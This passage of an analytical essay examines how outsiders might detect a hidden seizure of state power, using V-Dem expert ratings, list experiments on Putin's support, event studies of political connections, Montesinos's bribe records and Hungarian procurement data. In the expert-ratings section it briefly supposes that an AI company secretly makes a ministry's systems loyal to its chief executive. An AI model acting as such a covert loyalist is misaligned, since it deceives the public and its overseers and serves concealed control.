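V-Dem's researchers had already checked for another kind of bias and found that the experts' personal characteristics did not systematically predict their ratings, or explain why V-Dem's scores sometimes differed from those of Freedom House and Polity. This is good evidence that no single type of expert drives the results, but it cannot rule out a mood that all the experts share. In their 2024 reply to Little and Meng, Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers found little evidence that experts had become harsher over time. They also objected that the countable indicators covered only part of what democracy means.

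Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues used 19 rounds of the Bright Line Watch survey to look for a pessimistic mood among experts, comparing respondents who should have been more exposed to it with the rest. Experts were no more pessimistic about American democracy if they had answered more of the surveys, worked for V-Dem, or written about the subject on Twitter. The researchers acknowledged that this was not a direct test. The comparison also could not have detected a mood that had reached every political scientist equally.

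The most informative reply came from Weitzel, Gerring, Pemstein and Skaaning, several of whom work on V-Dem. They trained a model to predict expert ratings from easily observed facts about a country, then used those facts alone to work out what the ratings should have been in recent years. They called this method observable-to-subjective score mapping. The predicted ratings should have stayed flat if the experts had imagined the whole decline, and fallen as far as the real ratings if the experts were entirely right and the decline was visible in the facts. The predictions fell, but later and by less than some of the published indices, with a particularly large gap for Freedom House. At most, the average country had become modestly less democratic.

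So Little and Meng were partly right. The remaining gap between the experts' ratings and the facts could come from bias or from information that the experts had but that was missing from the model. Freedom House argued for the second explanation, saying that what is easy to count is not what matters most. That is surely true, but it isn't evidence that the experts have correctly judged what can't be counted.

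In a 2026 commentary that narrows the disagreement between the two sides, V-Dem's principal investigators found no downward trend in the average quality of elections among countries that still hold them. The decline was in freedom of expression and association, and more recently in the number of countries with elected leaders, because of coups such as those in the Sahel. Little and Meng mainly used indicators about elections, so it is not surprising that they saw little change. Ratings of expression and association depend far more on judgement, so the original disagreement about bias remains open for those two freedoms.

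Counts can be badly misleading, as they were for Botswana, where the same party governed from independence in 1966 and won every election for decades. Adam Przeworski and his colleagues, whose classification of regimes avoided judgement wherever it could, counted the country as a dictatorship because nobody could know whether a party that had never lost would leave if it did. V-Dem classed over fifty years of the party's rule as democratic. In 2024 the party lost and handed over power. V-Dem's experts had correctly judged how the party would respond to defeat before it had ever lost, and they would need to make the same kind of judgement to detect a hidden seizure. But they could study Botswana's politics openly, and nobody was trying to fool them.

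### Methods that leave the counts unchanged

Little and Meng mentioned subtler methods as one possible explanation for a worldwide pattern. For a hidden seizure, they are close to a requirement. A ruler who wants to go unnoticed will avoid whatever outsiders are known to count, and he usually has an alternative:

| What researchers count | What a careful ruler can do instead |
|---|---|
| Journalists in prison | Have a friendly businessman buy the newspaper |
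| Banned opposition parties | Bring tax and libel cases that exhaust their leaders |
| Leaders who break term limits | Put a loyal successor in office |
| Ruling parties that lose elections | Let the governing party lose, and control the winner too |

Each alternative weakens the count as evidence. If a seizer who buys newspapers is no more likely to jail journalists than a free government is, the number of journalists in prison has a likelihood ratio of 1. The count in the last row would mislead researchers. A patron who controls both major parties would produce regular changes of government, and researchers would record each one as a sign of healthy competition.

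Worldwide counts are also poorly suited to finding a single seized country. Suppose there are 60 national elections in a year and incumbents lose 35% of them, or 21. If hidden rulers had made defeat impossible in three of those countries, the expected number would fall to about 20. Chance alone commonly moves the total up or down by three or four, so nobody would notice the drop. Little and Meng were studying a global trend, for which their data are reasonable, but a flat trend is compatible with several hidden seizures.

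Some counts changed in the United States in 2025. Nord and colleagues report that President Trump signed 225 executive orders while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. The experts' rating for oversight of the executive fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4, on a scale from 0 to 4. These figures support each other, although a president whose party controls Congress may also get his way because its members agree with him. They also cite the Trump Action Tracker, run by Christina Pagel of University College London, which lists 2,651 actions and statements that resemble those of authoritarian regimes. This count depends on someone's judgment of each resemblance. Without a similar list for earlier presidents, an outsider can't say how many entries an ordinary administration would have produced.

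Experts can respond to methods of seizing power that nobody counts. If a businessman with ties to the president buys a newspaper and its investigations stop, a political scientist who reads it may lower her rating for media freedom, even though no journalist has gone to prison. A gap between the experts' ratings and the score predicted from observable facts could therefore be a useful lead. It is more useful if the ratings fall suddenly in one country but not in its neighbours, since a worldwide change in experts' mood should affect them all. An outsider can then ask the experts what they saw.

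Experts can only rate what they know about. Mauritius became an example of decline partly because the public learned that its government had been wiretapping people, and experts could hardly have lowered its score for wiretaps they didn't know about. If a faction controls a president through blackmail, or an AI company has secretly made the systems a ministry uses loyal to the company's chief executive, the experts will see the same elections, newspapers and court rulings as everyone else. Five of them will independently give the same answers as the year before, and their agreement would narrow V-Dem's uncertainty interval around a wrong score.

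Whoever seized power could also pressure the experts. V-Dem keeps their names confidential, and its model would give less weight to one planted expert who contradicted the others. But 61% of the experts were born in the main country they rate or live there, and in a small country the security services could probably guess most of the likely candidates. An expert who lives in the country is more likely to hear that the president no longer makes his own decisions, but also has more to lose by reporting it.

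## Surveys of citizens and the cost of opposing the government

V-Dem asks a few thousand experts about the world's governments. Surveys can instead question the people living under a hidden seizure of power. There may be millions of them, and some deal with the state every day, but they may not know that power has been seized. In *How will we know when we have lost our democracy?*, a New York Times essay reprinted by the Salt Lake Tribune in 2025, Levitsky, Lucan Way and Daniel Ziblatt claimed that most Venezuelans still believed they lived in a democracy more than a decade into Hugo Chávez's rule. The three political scientists considered his regime competitive authoritarian.

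### What Venezuelans told pollsters

The essay doesn't name a survey. The best match is probably the 2011 round of Latinobarómetro, a Chilean organisation's poll of 18 Latin American countries, conducted when Chávez had been president for twelve years. It covered 1,000 to 1,200 people in each country, according to GHDx's catalogue entry for the data, *Venezuela Latinobarometer 2011*. Latinobarómetro's *Latinobarometro Informe 2011* (2011) reports that Venezuelans rated their own democracy 7.3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. The regional average was 6.4, and only Uruguayans and Costa Ricans rated their own countries higher than Venezuelans did. Venezuelans rated democracy in the United States 7.1, while Latin Americans as a whole rated Venezuela's 4.7.

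For the average to be 7.3, at least about 46% of Venezuelan respondents must have answered above 5. The share would be that low only if all of them chose 10 and everyone else chose 5. Real answers are more spread out, so the share above 5 was almost certainly a majority. An earlier Latinobarómetro survey is consistent with this. It found that 59% of Venezuelans were satisfied with how their democracy worked, compared with 37% across the region (Los Angeles Times' *What Chavez opponents don’t want to read* (2008)).

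Fear is unlikely to be the main explanation. In 2011 only 49% of Venezuelans told Latinobarómetro that they approved of Chávez's government, so many were willing to withhold approval in front of an interviewer. Latinobarómetro thinks that people judge a democracy by its results rather than its institutions and rules. In the same survey, 39% of Venezuelans said that their country was governed for the good of all its people, compared with 26% across the region. Venezuelans and Chávez's foreign critics may have been judging the country's democracy by different standards.

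Foreigners weren't neutral judges either. Nicaraguans, whose own government was also left-wing, gave Venezuela 6.2, while Costa Ricans gave it 3.5. The region's average rating of Venezuela had also risen since 2010, which Latinobarómetro attributed partly to the news that Chávez was ill.

Citizens' ratings of their own democracy would have been a poor way to identify a state where power had been seized. Chileans rated theirs 6.9, even though the presidency had passed to the opposition at an election the year before. An outsider with only these ratings would have suspected Chile before Venezuela. This is less surprising given Pepinsky's account of authoritarian rule, under which life can be ordinary.

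### Why people hide what they think

In harsher states, people may know who rules them but not say so. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Someone deciding what to say in public weighs the discomfort of lying against what he might lose by being honest, such as his job, his friends or his freedom. He has little to gain by speaking out, because his own statement will hardly affect whether the government survives. But honesty becomes safer as more people speak out, because the police can't arrest everyone. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of others who must openly oppose the government before he will.

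Suppose ten citizens have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first speaks out alone. Everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak out, so nobody joins him, and a pollster finds 10% opposition. Then one of the citizens with a threshold of 2 loses his job, and his threshold drops to 1. He joins the first, which makes two opponents and brings in the next citizen, and so on until nine of the ten oppose the government. A change in one person's feelings has raised public opposition from 10% to 90%.

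Kuran used this mechanism to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure in early 1989 but had mostly fallen by the end of the year. Nobody, including the rulers, could see the thresholds. High public support is therefore weak evidence that people are content, and a long calm is weak evidence that it will last.

The theory is limited when a seizure is hidden, because citizens, like V-Dem's experts, can't report a seizure they don't know about. A pollster would find no secret opposition to it, however well he protected his respondents.

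### How a list experiment works

A list experiment lets people report a sensitive opinion without disclosing that they personally hold it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees a short list of harmless items, and the other sees the same list plus a sensitive one. Everyone says how many items apply to them, but not which. Because the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their average answers estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive item applies.

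*Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2015) describes a classic American example. Respondents counted how many events on a list, such as a higher petrol tax, would make them angry. Southerners counted 1.95 on average. Those whose list also included a black family moving in next door counted 2.37, so about 42% of them would be angry about the family.

In January and March 2015, Frye and colleagues used the method to measure support for Vladimir Putin. The Levada Center, a respected Russian pollster, interviewed about 1,600 people each time. When asked directly, 86% in January and 88% in March said they supported Putin's activities. The lists, which put him beside other Russian politicians or past leaders, gave estimates between 79% and 81%, five to nine points lower. The researchers concluded that most of his support was genuine.

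The lists do not protect respondents who support none of the politicians named. If the list includes Putin, a truthful answer of zero reveals that they don't support him, so they might say one instead. Frye and colleagues calculated that Putin's support in January would have been only 44% to 47% if everyone who said one had been hiding a zero, but they thought it implausible that most of these people were lying.

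### The dispute over the gap

By 2021 the gap was much larger. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?*, repeated the experiments in five surveys between November 2020 and June 2022, again with about 1,600 people in each of the 2020 and 2021 rounds. They also ran placebo tests with people whom Russians had no obvious reason to fear discussing, such as Fidel Castro:

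| Survey | Support for Putin, direct question | Support for Putin, lists of politicians | Gap for Putin | Gap for Castro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | 88% | 79–80% | 8–9 points | 9 points |
| March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% | 19–23 points | 22 points |
| June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 points | 14 points |

Frye and colleagues think the 2021 gap for Putin is more likely to come from artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount items on a longer list whether or not they are sensitive, than from people pretending to support him. If the gap did measure pretence, about a fifth of Russians were pretending to support Putin, but about as many were pretending to support Castro. Leonid Brezhnev, the long-dead Soviet leader, also had a gap of 22 points.

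One could correct for this by adding Castro's gap to Putin's list estimate, which gives 77% for June 2022. The researchers also tried lists of everyday statements instead of politicians. With those lists, the same correction gives 86%, slightly more than the 84% who supported Putin when asked directly. Each list estimate has a margin of error of about nine points, compared with two for the direct question.

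In early 2021, support for Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader whom the authorities had just jailed, was about 20% whether people were asked directly or through lists. But if the lists undercounted him as they did Castro, he was much more popular than people admitted, and some Russians were hiding their views. Frye and colleagues think Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested, but they don't rule out some concealment.

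IStories (2024), a Russian investigative news outlet, objected that the researchers had not explained why the deflation had grown so much since 2015. Levada had switched from paper to tablets and taken over the random assignment of respondents, but the researchers had no evidence that either change was responsible. Russians may also have become more careful about every political question, in which case Castro is no longer a good placebo. Roughly half of the people Levada approached refused to take part, and a list experiment cannot measure their opinions.

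Changes in support are easier to measure than its level, because any bias that stays constant cancels out when researchers compare two dates. Between June 2021 and June 2022, a period that includes Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Putin's support rose by 15 points on both the direct question and the list of past leaders. An outsider who suspects a seizure of power would therefore learn most from an experiment that was already running before it.

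### What it costs to oppose the government

Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt propose looking at what happens to people who oppose the government. They argue that citizens in a democracy can publish criticism, support an opposition candidate or protest peacefully without fear of retaliation. When people have to think twice about doing so because of a credible threat of government punishment, they no longer live in a full democracy. In their May 2025 Salt Lake Tribune essay, they concluded that the United States had crossed into competitive authoritarianism by this test.

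To apply the test, outsiders need things they can count and an earlier period or another group to compare them with. The table uses the essay and a longer article by Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt (2026), *The Price of American Authoritarianism*:

| Cost | What outsiders could count | What the three reported for the United States in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | Investigations of critics and of allies | Actual or threatened investigations of dozens of public figures |
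| Tax audits | Audits of opposition donors | Plans to target Democratic donors, according to the *Wall Street Journal* |
| Lost contracts and grants | Cancellations, by the recipient's politics | A freeze on $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard; a ban on federal work for leading law firms |
| Loss of lawyers | Share of the government's challengers with a top firm | About 75% in Trump's first term, 15% in 2025 |
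| Loss of donors | Giving by people who gave before | Cuts by Reid Hoffman, one of the Democrats' largest donors, and others |
| Self-censorship | Cancelled programmes and dropped stories | The end of Stephen Colbert's show on CBS; no count of dropped stories |

The figure for lawyers is the most useful because it has a baseline. The *Washington Post* calculated it for plaintiffs who challenged Trump's executive orders. Outsiders can repeat the count from court records, and a government would find it hard to change who signed the filings. The administration had threatened to cancel the contracts of some firms' clients, which could plausibly explain the change. But the orders differed between the two terms, and some firms may have dropped this work for other reasons. It would help to compare firms whose clients depend on federal contracts with similar firms whose clients don't. If only the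 first group withdrew, fear of losing business is the likely explanation.

The evidence on donors is weaker. Hoffman said he feared retribution, but donors may also give less after their party loses an election. Self-censorship is harder still to measure. As Levitsky and colleagues acknowledge, the public can see that a network has cancelled a programme but can't know how many stories editors decided not to run. Even a cancellation may have other causes, and CBS gave financial reasons for ending Colbert's show. A list experiment among journalists might help, with "dropped a story for fear of the government" as the sensitive item. It would need a placebo item and several thousand journalists to give a precise estimate.

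The same risks discourage people from acting on what they know. The Salt Lake Tribune essay describes university presidents, law partners and chief executives who would all be better off if somebody resisted, but who each have reason to give in. They are people with a lot to lose, and they face the problem Kuran describes, in which each person waits for enough others to act first. Open defiance can make others more willing to resist. Harvard, for example, refused some of the administration's demands, and Microsoft dropped a law firm that had settled with the administration and hired one that was fighting it.

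### Punishment or law enforcement

A supporter of the administration could accept most of the table and still reject the conclusion. Prosecutors are supposed to investigate mortgage fraud, which the administration accused New York's attorney general, Letitia James, of committing. The government must also enforce civil-rights law, so its investigations of some 60 universities over antisemitism might be proper.

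Levitsky and colleagues reply that determined investigators can find an infraction in almost anyone's paperwork, so the evidence of abuse is whom they choose to investigate. The researchers write that the Justice Department dropped a case against Tom Homan, Trump's "border czar", although undercover FBI agents had recorded him accepting $50,000 in cash. Homan denies wrongdoing. They also point out that under the three previous presidents the department investigated politicians of both parties, including Joe Biden's son.

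These are selected cases, and a count would be more convincing. Suppose that 20 critics of a government and 20 of its allies have made the same mistake on a mortgage form. If prosecutors investigate ten of the critics and one of the allies, neutral enforcement is unlikely to explain the difference. Outsiders need the rate for both groups, as with the businessman's mining licences, but the allies' rate is hard to obtain because nobody has checked their forms.

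Outsiders can also look at what happens to people who win lawsuits against the government. Speaking alongside Levitsky at Harvard Kennedy School, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth said that winning a lawsuit settles the conflict in a democracy, but elsewhere the government finds other ways to hurt the winner. A government that was only enforcing the law should usually stop when it loses. If winners soon face new audits or investigations more often than similar people who never sued, retaliation is the better explanation.

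Even clear retaliation doesn't prove that anyone has seized power. The FBI harassed civil rights activists for years, and Richard Nixon tried to use the tax authorities against his rivals, but Nixon had to resign. Levitsky and colleagues think these abuses were more limited than those of 2025. They also say the American government can still lose elections, so by their own account the test has found unfair political competition, not a completed seizure.

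The penalties for opposing the government are also selective. In the spring of 2025, ordinary Americans attended rallies and town hall meetings while law firms and donors kept quiet. A national poll on whether people feel free to criticise the government could give a reassuring result because the government has little reason to punish most respondents. It would be better to survey the people whose opposition could make a difference.

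### When nobody needs to be punished

*Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) shows that visible repression can fall while total repression rises. In its model, activists decide whether to organise, and the government then either gives in or represses them. The government can hide the repression with some effort, and the public decides whether to protest based on what it sees. If hiding becomes easier, the government conceals more of its repression and also represses more, because it runs less risk of provoking protest. An outsider who counts arrests would think the government was becoming more tolerant. The paper also finds, in records of Brazil's military regime, that revealed and concealed repression tended to move in opposite directions.

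Counts of repression are also too low when deterrence works, because a government has nobody to punish if its opponents are too frightened to organise. Titova and colleagues tried to correct for both causes of undercounting in Russia from 2020 to 2025 by combining reports of repression with surveys about activists. Visible repression rose, but their estimate of total repression was close to its maximum throughout. The estimate depends on their model being right and on Russians answering the surveys honestly.

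A ruler might leave critics alone if his AI systems do the work that strikers could once have stopped, because the critics can't hurt him. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of such rulers visibly punish critics and 20% of free governments do so at some point. The likelihood ratio is then 0.25, so an outsider who finds punishment should think this kind of seizure less likely.

What people risk by opposing the government is most useful as a warning sign while whoever is taking power still needs other people to cooperate. If critics can later speak freely, outsiders should check whether their criticism has any effect, for instance whether ministers still resign after newspapers expose them and whether the government still drops bills that most of the public opposes.

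## Stock prices, bribe records and public contracts

People who won't tell a pollster who runs their country may still act on that knowledge when their own money is at stake. Investors sell shares in a company when its political protector falls ill. A secret ruler has to pay the officials he corrupts, and his friends can collect public money only if a public body signs a contract with them. Evidence of these trades, payments and contracts can reveal control that officials deny, though outsiders often get it years late.

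### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed the value of a company. Researchers first measure how the company's shares move with the market during an ordinary period. In the simplest version, the expected return is α + β × (market return), where β is how strongly the shares follow the market and α is their average return when the market is flat. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

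Suppose a construction company has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. A rumour spreads that a businessman is in hospital, and that day the market falls 2% and the company's shares fall 6%. The expected return was −2.4%, so the abnormal return is −3.6%. If the businessman holds no office and owns no part of the company, investors seem to think he matters to it for some other reason. When news may spread slowly, researchers add up the abnormal returns over several days and compare the total with the shares' normal fluctuations.

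### Rumours about Suharto's health

Suharto ruled Indonesia for three decades, and businesspeople in Jakarta knew that his family and friends profited from his rule. In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), the economist Raymond Fisman used rumours about Suharto's health to estimate how much. A Jakarta consulting firm had rated the 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 by how much their profits depended on political connections. Companies belonging to Suharto's children got a 5. Fisman compared the stock returns of 79 listed companies from these groups during six episodes between 1995 and 1997 when investors heard that Suharto might be unwell.

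The more dependent companies did worse in all six cases. In the clearest one, early July 1996, each step up the scale went with an additional loss of about one percentage point, so a company rated 5 lost nearly four points more than a company rated 1. Taken individually, only three of the six results were statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

These rumours made Suharto's departure only somewhat more likely, so the share price falls after them could not directly show the value of his protection. Fisman judged how seriously investors took each rumour by how much further the Jakarta index fell than other Asian markets would predict. For every extra 1% fall in the index, a company's share price fell a further 0.28 percentage points for each step up the scale. He then asked investment bankers how far the index would fall if Suharto died suddenly, and their most common answer was 20%.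 With a fall that large, a company's shares would lose about 5.8 more points for each step, or about 23 points over the four steps from the bottom of the scale to the top.

Fisman admits that this figure is a long extrapolation from much smaller movements. He also found no systematic gap when Suharto fell in May 1998, but by then the currency had collapsed, there were riots, few shares were trading, and the new president was an ally of the old one. The basic finding is more reliable, because shares in connected companies did not fall more than others when Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997, or after bad days on Wall Street, so they weren't simply more sensitive to bad news.

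Anyone with the share prices and the consultants' ratings could have done most of this analysis at the time. But the consultants already knew who was close to Suharto, so the prices measured a connection that insiders had identified. To find an unknown patron, an outsider would need a list of suspects and would have to check whether companies that depend on the state lose value whenever a suspect is in hospital or in court.

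Share prices also move somewhat in free countries when a powerful politician dies. Fisman cites an earlier study of the US senator Henry Jackson, whose unexpected death lowered the share prices of companies with ties to him and raised those of companies with ties to his successor on the Senate Armed Services Committee, though the effects were quite small. A large fall across several industries when a man becomes sick would be harder to explain innocently, particularly if he had no official authority over any of them.

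### Shares that rose before secret coups

Investors could read about Suharto's health in the newspapers. Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (2011), asked whether share prices also responded to top-secret decisions. They studied American and allied plans to overthrow governments in Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. Four of these governments had nationalised foreign companies' property, and Congo's had threatened to. The researchers used declassified documents to date 22 secret decisions and actions between 1952 and 1973. One was President Eisenhower's approval, on 11 July 1953, of the coup in Iran, which began five weeks later. A few were decisions to call a plan off, which should have lowered share prices.

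The researchers estimated that a company whose entire value the government had nationalised would gain 9.4% in the four days beginning with an approval, and 13.4% in 16 days, after allowing for market movements. The companies in the study had on average only about 18% of their market value at stake, so the typical gain over four days was less than 2%.

The effect was small but is hard to attribute to chance. Eight of the 22 events produced returns in the top tenth of the normal range, when chance alone would produce about two. The effect disappeared when the researchers shifted the dates by up to 40 days in either direction, and similar companies with nothing to gain did not show it. It remained when they excluded every day on which the *New York Times* had mentioned the country and its leader. Cuba was the exception, perhaps because the plans against Fidel Castro were an open secret or because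 traders expected them to fail.

Dube and colleagues could not tell who was trading, but the planners and the companies had close ties. Allen Dulles, who directed the CIA when it overthrew Guatemala's government, had sat on the board of United Fruit, the company that stood to gain most. The researchers attribute about three quarters of the total rise in share prices for the four successful coups to the secret decisions, and a quarter to the coups themselves.

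An outsider is much less likely to have been able to notice at the time. The table compares the estimated gains with how much the same shares normally moved. The last column is twice the daily standard deviation in the study, because random movements over four days are about twice as large as over one.

| Company and country | Share of company's value at stake | Estimated four-day gain | Typical four-day fluctuation |
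|---|---|---|---|
| United Fruit, Guatemala | 15% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Anglo-Iranian Oil, Iran | 31% | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Union Minière, Congo | 34% | about 7.6% | 5.4% |

By chance alone, United Fruit's shares would have risen by 2.4% or more in about one in seven four-day periods. The Guatemalan data cover roughly 300 such periods, so an outsider would have seen about 40 such rises, but there were only three approvals to find. The researchers found the pattern because they knew which dates to check, and in the 1950s only the planners and anyone they had told knew those dates.

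An outsider might have done a little better by watching trading volumes, which also rose, or by looking for unexplained gains in several companies that would profit from the same event. But if someone seized power without changing any listed company's profits, traders would have nothing to act on.

### What Montesinos paid

Bribes are better evidence than share prices if somebody records them, as Vladimiro Montesinos did in Peru in the 1990s. Montesinos was President Alberto Fujimori's adviser and ran the intelligence service. According to McMillan and Zoido, in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), he also ran the country in Fujimori's name. Throughout the period they studied, 1998 to 2000, Peru had a constitution, opposition parties, elections, courts and a private press. Peru is probably the best-documented case of something close to a hidden seizure of power, although Fujimori had openly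 closed Congress in a self-coup in 1992 and later allowed an elected one to return.

Montesinos made people sign receipts for their bribes and filmed them taking the cash. He was dealing with more than 1,600 people and needed records to keep track of what each had promised. The tapes also gave him leverage over everyone in them, and over Fujimori, who could not safely fire him.

| Whom Montesinos paid | Usual payment per month | Estimated total per month |
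|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000–10,000 | $250,000 |
| Politicians | $5,000–20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Owners of the three largest television channels | $500,000–1.5 million | over $3 million for all channels |

The figures for judges are partly guesswork, because many of their receipts are missing and it isn't clear how often he paid them. But the gap is far too large for this to matter. The most popular channel alone cost him five times as much as all the opposition politicians together. For $500,000 a month, another channel let him review each day's news before it aired and agreed to broadcast nothing about election candidates without his written approval.

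McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on Montesinos's power. They argue that it was expensive to bribe partly because he needed every popular channel. A single one could tell the whole country what he was doing, so each owner could demand a large bribe. He needed only some of the politicians and judges, so if one politician asked for too much, he could bribe another. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress after the 2000 election, and ten more votes would give it a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch sides and five to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. In the Supreme Court, he needed three of the five judges.

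The other reason is that television can reach everyone with the same news at the same time. People who know about an abuse may still do nothing if they don't know whether others have heard of it. This is a version of Kuran's problem of citizens waiting for one another. Once everyone has seen the same broadcast, they all know that the others have heard about the abuse too.

However, the size of a bribe depends on more than the recipient's importance. Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars would not have tempted them. Judges were also cheap to bribe because Fujimori had already weakened the courts. By 1997, 73% of judges held provisional posts from which the government could dismiss them. Bribes might look quite different in a country with secure judges. McMillan and Zoido also stress that the checks on power depend on one another. In 1997, for example, Channel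 2 reported on torture by the intelligence service. The government then stripped the channel's majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, of his citizenship, and a compliant judge handed control to other shareholders.

### How the videotapes came out

Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took a tape from his office that showed him paying a congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to join Fujimori's side. The tape reached two opposition congressmen, who played it at a press conference in a Lima hotel on 14 September 2000. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down. But he had never bribed Channel N, a cable news channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers, and it showed the tape repeatedly. Activists put up large screens in the streets for people who couldn't afford a subscription. The bribed channels soon began to show the tape too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned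 by fax.

The tape succeeded partly because the government was already weak. The economy had slowed, and a blatantly rigged election in May had brought protesters into the streets. In Ukraine that same year, an opposition politician released secret recordings in which President Leonid Kuchma seemed to order officials to manipulate votes and harass his opponents. Thousands protested, but Kuchma stayed in office.

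Outsiders could have learned a good deal without the tapes. A dozen opposition politicians changed sides within a few weeks. State spending on advertising, which helped reward friendly newspapers and channels, rose by 52% between 1997 and 1999. By 2000, Montesinos's appointees held all 17 of the top military posts, and 13 of them had been his classmates at the military academy. An outsider could have found the classmates by comparing a list of generals with an old class register.

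American intelligence officers had known much earlier. In Fujimori's first year in office, retired Peruvian generals told them that the intelligence apparatus was "in effect running the state". The CIA still treated Montesinos as an ally and reportedly paid him millions of dollars over the decade.

### Public contracts in Hungary

Few people who hold power secretly keep records of their bribes, but many governments publish their contracts. Researchers check these for tenders with a single bidder, a few well-connected suppliers that win a growing share of the money, and winners that change when the government does. All of these can have innocent causes. For instance, a tender may have one bidder because only one company makes the product.

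Hungary has one of the longest records. The Corruption Research Center Budapest (CRCB), a research group that is strongly critical of Viktor Orbán's government, has collected data on public contracts since the late 1990s. It compares companies linked to thirteen people close to Orbán or his party, Fidesz, with all other Hungarian companies. CRCB's *Corruption Risk in Hungarian Public Procurement* (2026) reports how often each group won a contract for which nobody else had bid:

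| Year | Connected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 45% | 30% |
| 2024 | 66% | 26% |
| 2025 | 71% | 29% |

The gap between the two groups of companies is more informative than either group's figure alone. Single bids were already common in Hungary before Orbán returned to power in 2010, but CRCB found no real difference between the two groups in that period. New Eastern Europe (2020) puts the share of single bids at 25–33% between 2006 and 2015, compared with at most 12% in older EU member states.

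Tóth (2025), in *EU Taxpayers’ Contribution to Building the Orbán Kleptocracy*, calculates that the connected companies' share of total contract value also rose, from 0.8% in 1999–2010 to 15.2% afterwards. Companies linked to Lőrinc Mészáros, a gas fitter from Orbán's childhood village, went from no public contracts to 701 between 2011 and 2023.

This increase is partly a result of how CRCB made its list. It chose the thirteen names between 2017 and 2025, when it was already clear who had prospered. The most successful contractors of one period will have been less successful in the period before. A more convincing method would be to name a politician's friends and relatives on the day he takes office and then count the contracts they win.

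The difference in single bids may also be smaller than it looks, because connected companies tend to work in construction and other fields where competition differs. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, a *Financial Times* analysis that adjusted for sector found that connected companies were about a third more likely than others to win uncontested tenders. That is still favouritism, but a much weaker signal than 71% against 29%.

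### How to misread a contract figure

CRCB's *The share of contracts won by Orbán's allies* (2026) reports that 71% of the allies' contracts in 2025 had a single bidder, but only 6.6% of Hungary's single-bid contracts went to the allies. It corrected an April 2026 claim in *The Economist* that 75% of the country's single-bid contracts had gone to companies associated with them.

Both figures can be true because the allies won few contracts, though often large ones. A contract is about 2.4 times as likely to have a single bidder if the winner is connected (71% divided by 29%). CRCB's figures imply that connected companies won about 3% of all contracts, so the chance that the winner is connected rises from about 3% to between 6% and 7% when there is only one bidder. One uncontested tender is therefore weak evidence that the winner is connected.

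Counts of contracts won can also mislead. CRCB found a company that had bid for 556 contracts in one Hungarian town and won them all, according to Telex's *In one Hungarian municipality, a company has bid on 556 public procurement* (2023). But a town can choose a supplier once and then place hundreds of orders under the same framework agreement. If that happened here, the 556 wins would be much closer to one piece of evidence than to 556.

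CRCB's own "odds of winning" has a similar problem. It is the number of contracts won divided by one more than the number of losing bids. Companies linked to the businessman Gyula Balásy scored 140 in 2024 on contracts from the National Communication Office, which runs government publicity campaigns. CRCB points out that this is 233 times the median for companies without political ties. When nobody else bids, however, the formula gives the number of contracts won. The score means that his companies won 140 contracts without a rival bid. That is striking, but the score would double if the office split each contract in two.

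### Where the contracts cluster

A high national rate of corruption does not alone show that someone has captured the state. Fazekas and Tóth (2014) argue that under state capture, corrupt actors cluster around particular state bodies. Outsiders should therefore look at individual offices. In the first nine months of 2025, 253 of the 254 contracts awarded by Hungary's communications office had no competition, according to CRCB's *The New Trends of Corruption Risk in Hungarian Public Procurement* (2026). CRCB rated the office of Hungary's parliament among the best state bodies. National habits or a shortage of companies can't easily explain this contrast, which gives investigators a place to start. The worst office was the one that paid for government messages, and Montesinos also spent most of his bribe money on controlling what people heard.

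Changes of government provide another test. After opposition parties took over a number of Hungarian towns from Fidesz in 2019, CRCB interviewed municipal experts about what contracts had cost before and after. The experts said that uncontested or connected suppliers had charged well above the market price. CRCB assumed overcharging of 20% to 40% in its own estimates, and the experts thought it had been even higher. They were relying on memory rather than audited prices, but outsiders could repeat the comparison with invoices wherever an incumbent loses.

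### What happens when the seizer knows the indicator

The European Commission used single-bid tenders as a key sign of corruption when it began to freeze Hungary's EU funds in 2022. In the first seven months of 2023, the overall share of single-bid contracts fell, but CRCB (2023) found that the share of tenders not open to all bidders rose considerably. Officials may have switched from one way of avoiding competition to another.

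The connected companies' contracts suggest the same thing. In 2023, only about 3% of their EU-funded contracts had a single bidder, compared with 70% of those funded by Hungary. A year later, the EU-funded share was back up to 50%. Officials may have taken more care when the EU was paying and watching. An outsider who saw only the EU-funded contracts from 2023 would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

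A government can also make the data harder to get. In the second half of 2023, Hungary's procurement authority blocked automated downloads, saying this protected its website from malicious activity. CRCB has since had to download the documents by hand. Ownership is even harder to check. Tóth says it is unclear whether Mészáros really owns his companies or holds them for Orbán's family. Researchers could connect him to Orbán because their friendship was well known, but a more careful patron would choose someone with no visible tie to himself.

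### South Africa's Zondo Commission

Contracts rarely show whether a ruler is enriching his friends or being controlled by them. In Hungary, CRCB puts the prime minister at the centre. In South Africa, people came to suspect that a family of suppliers was choosing the ministers.

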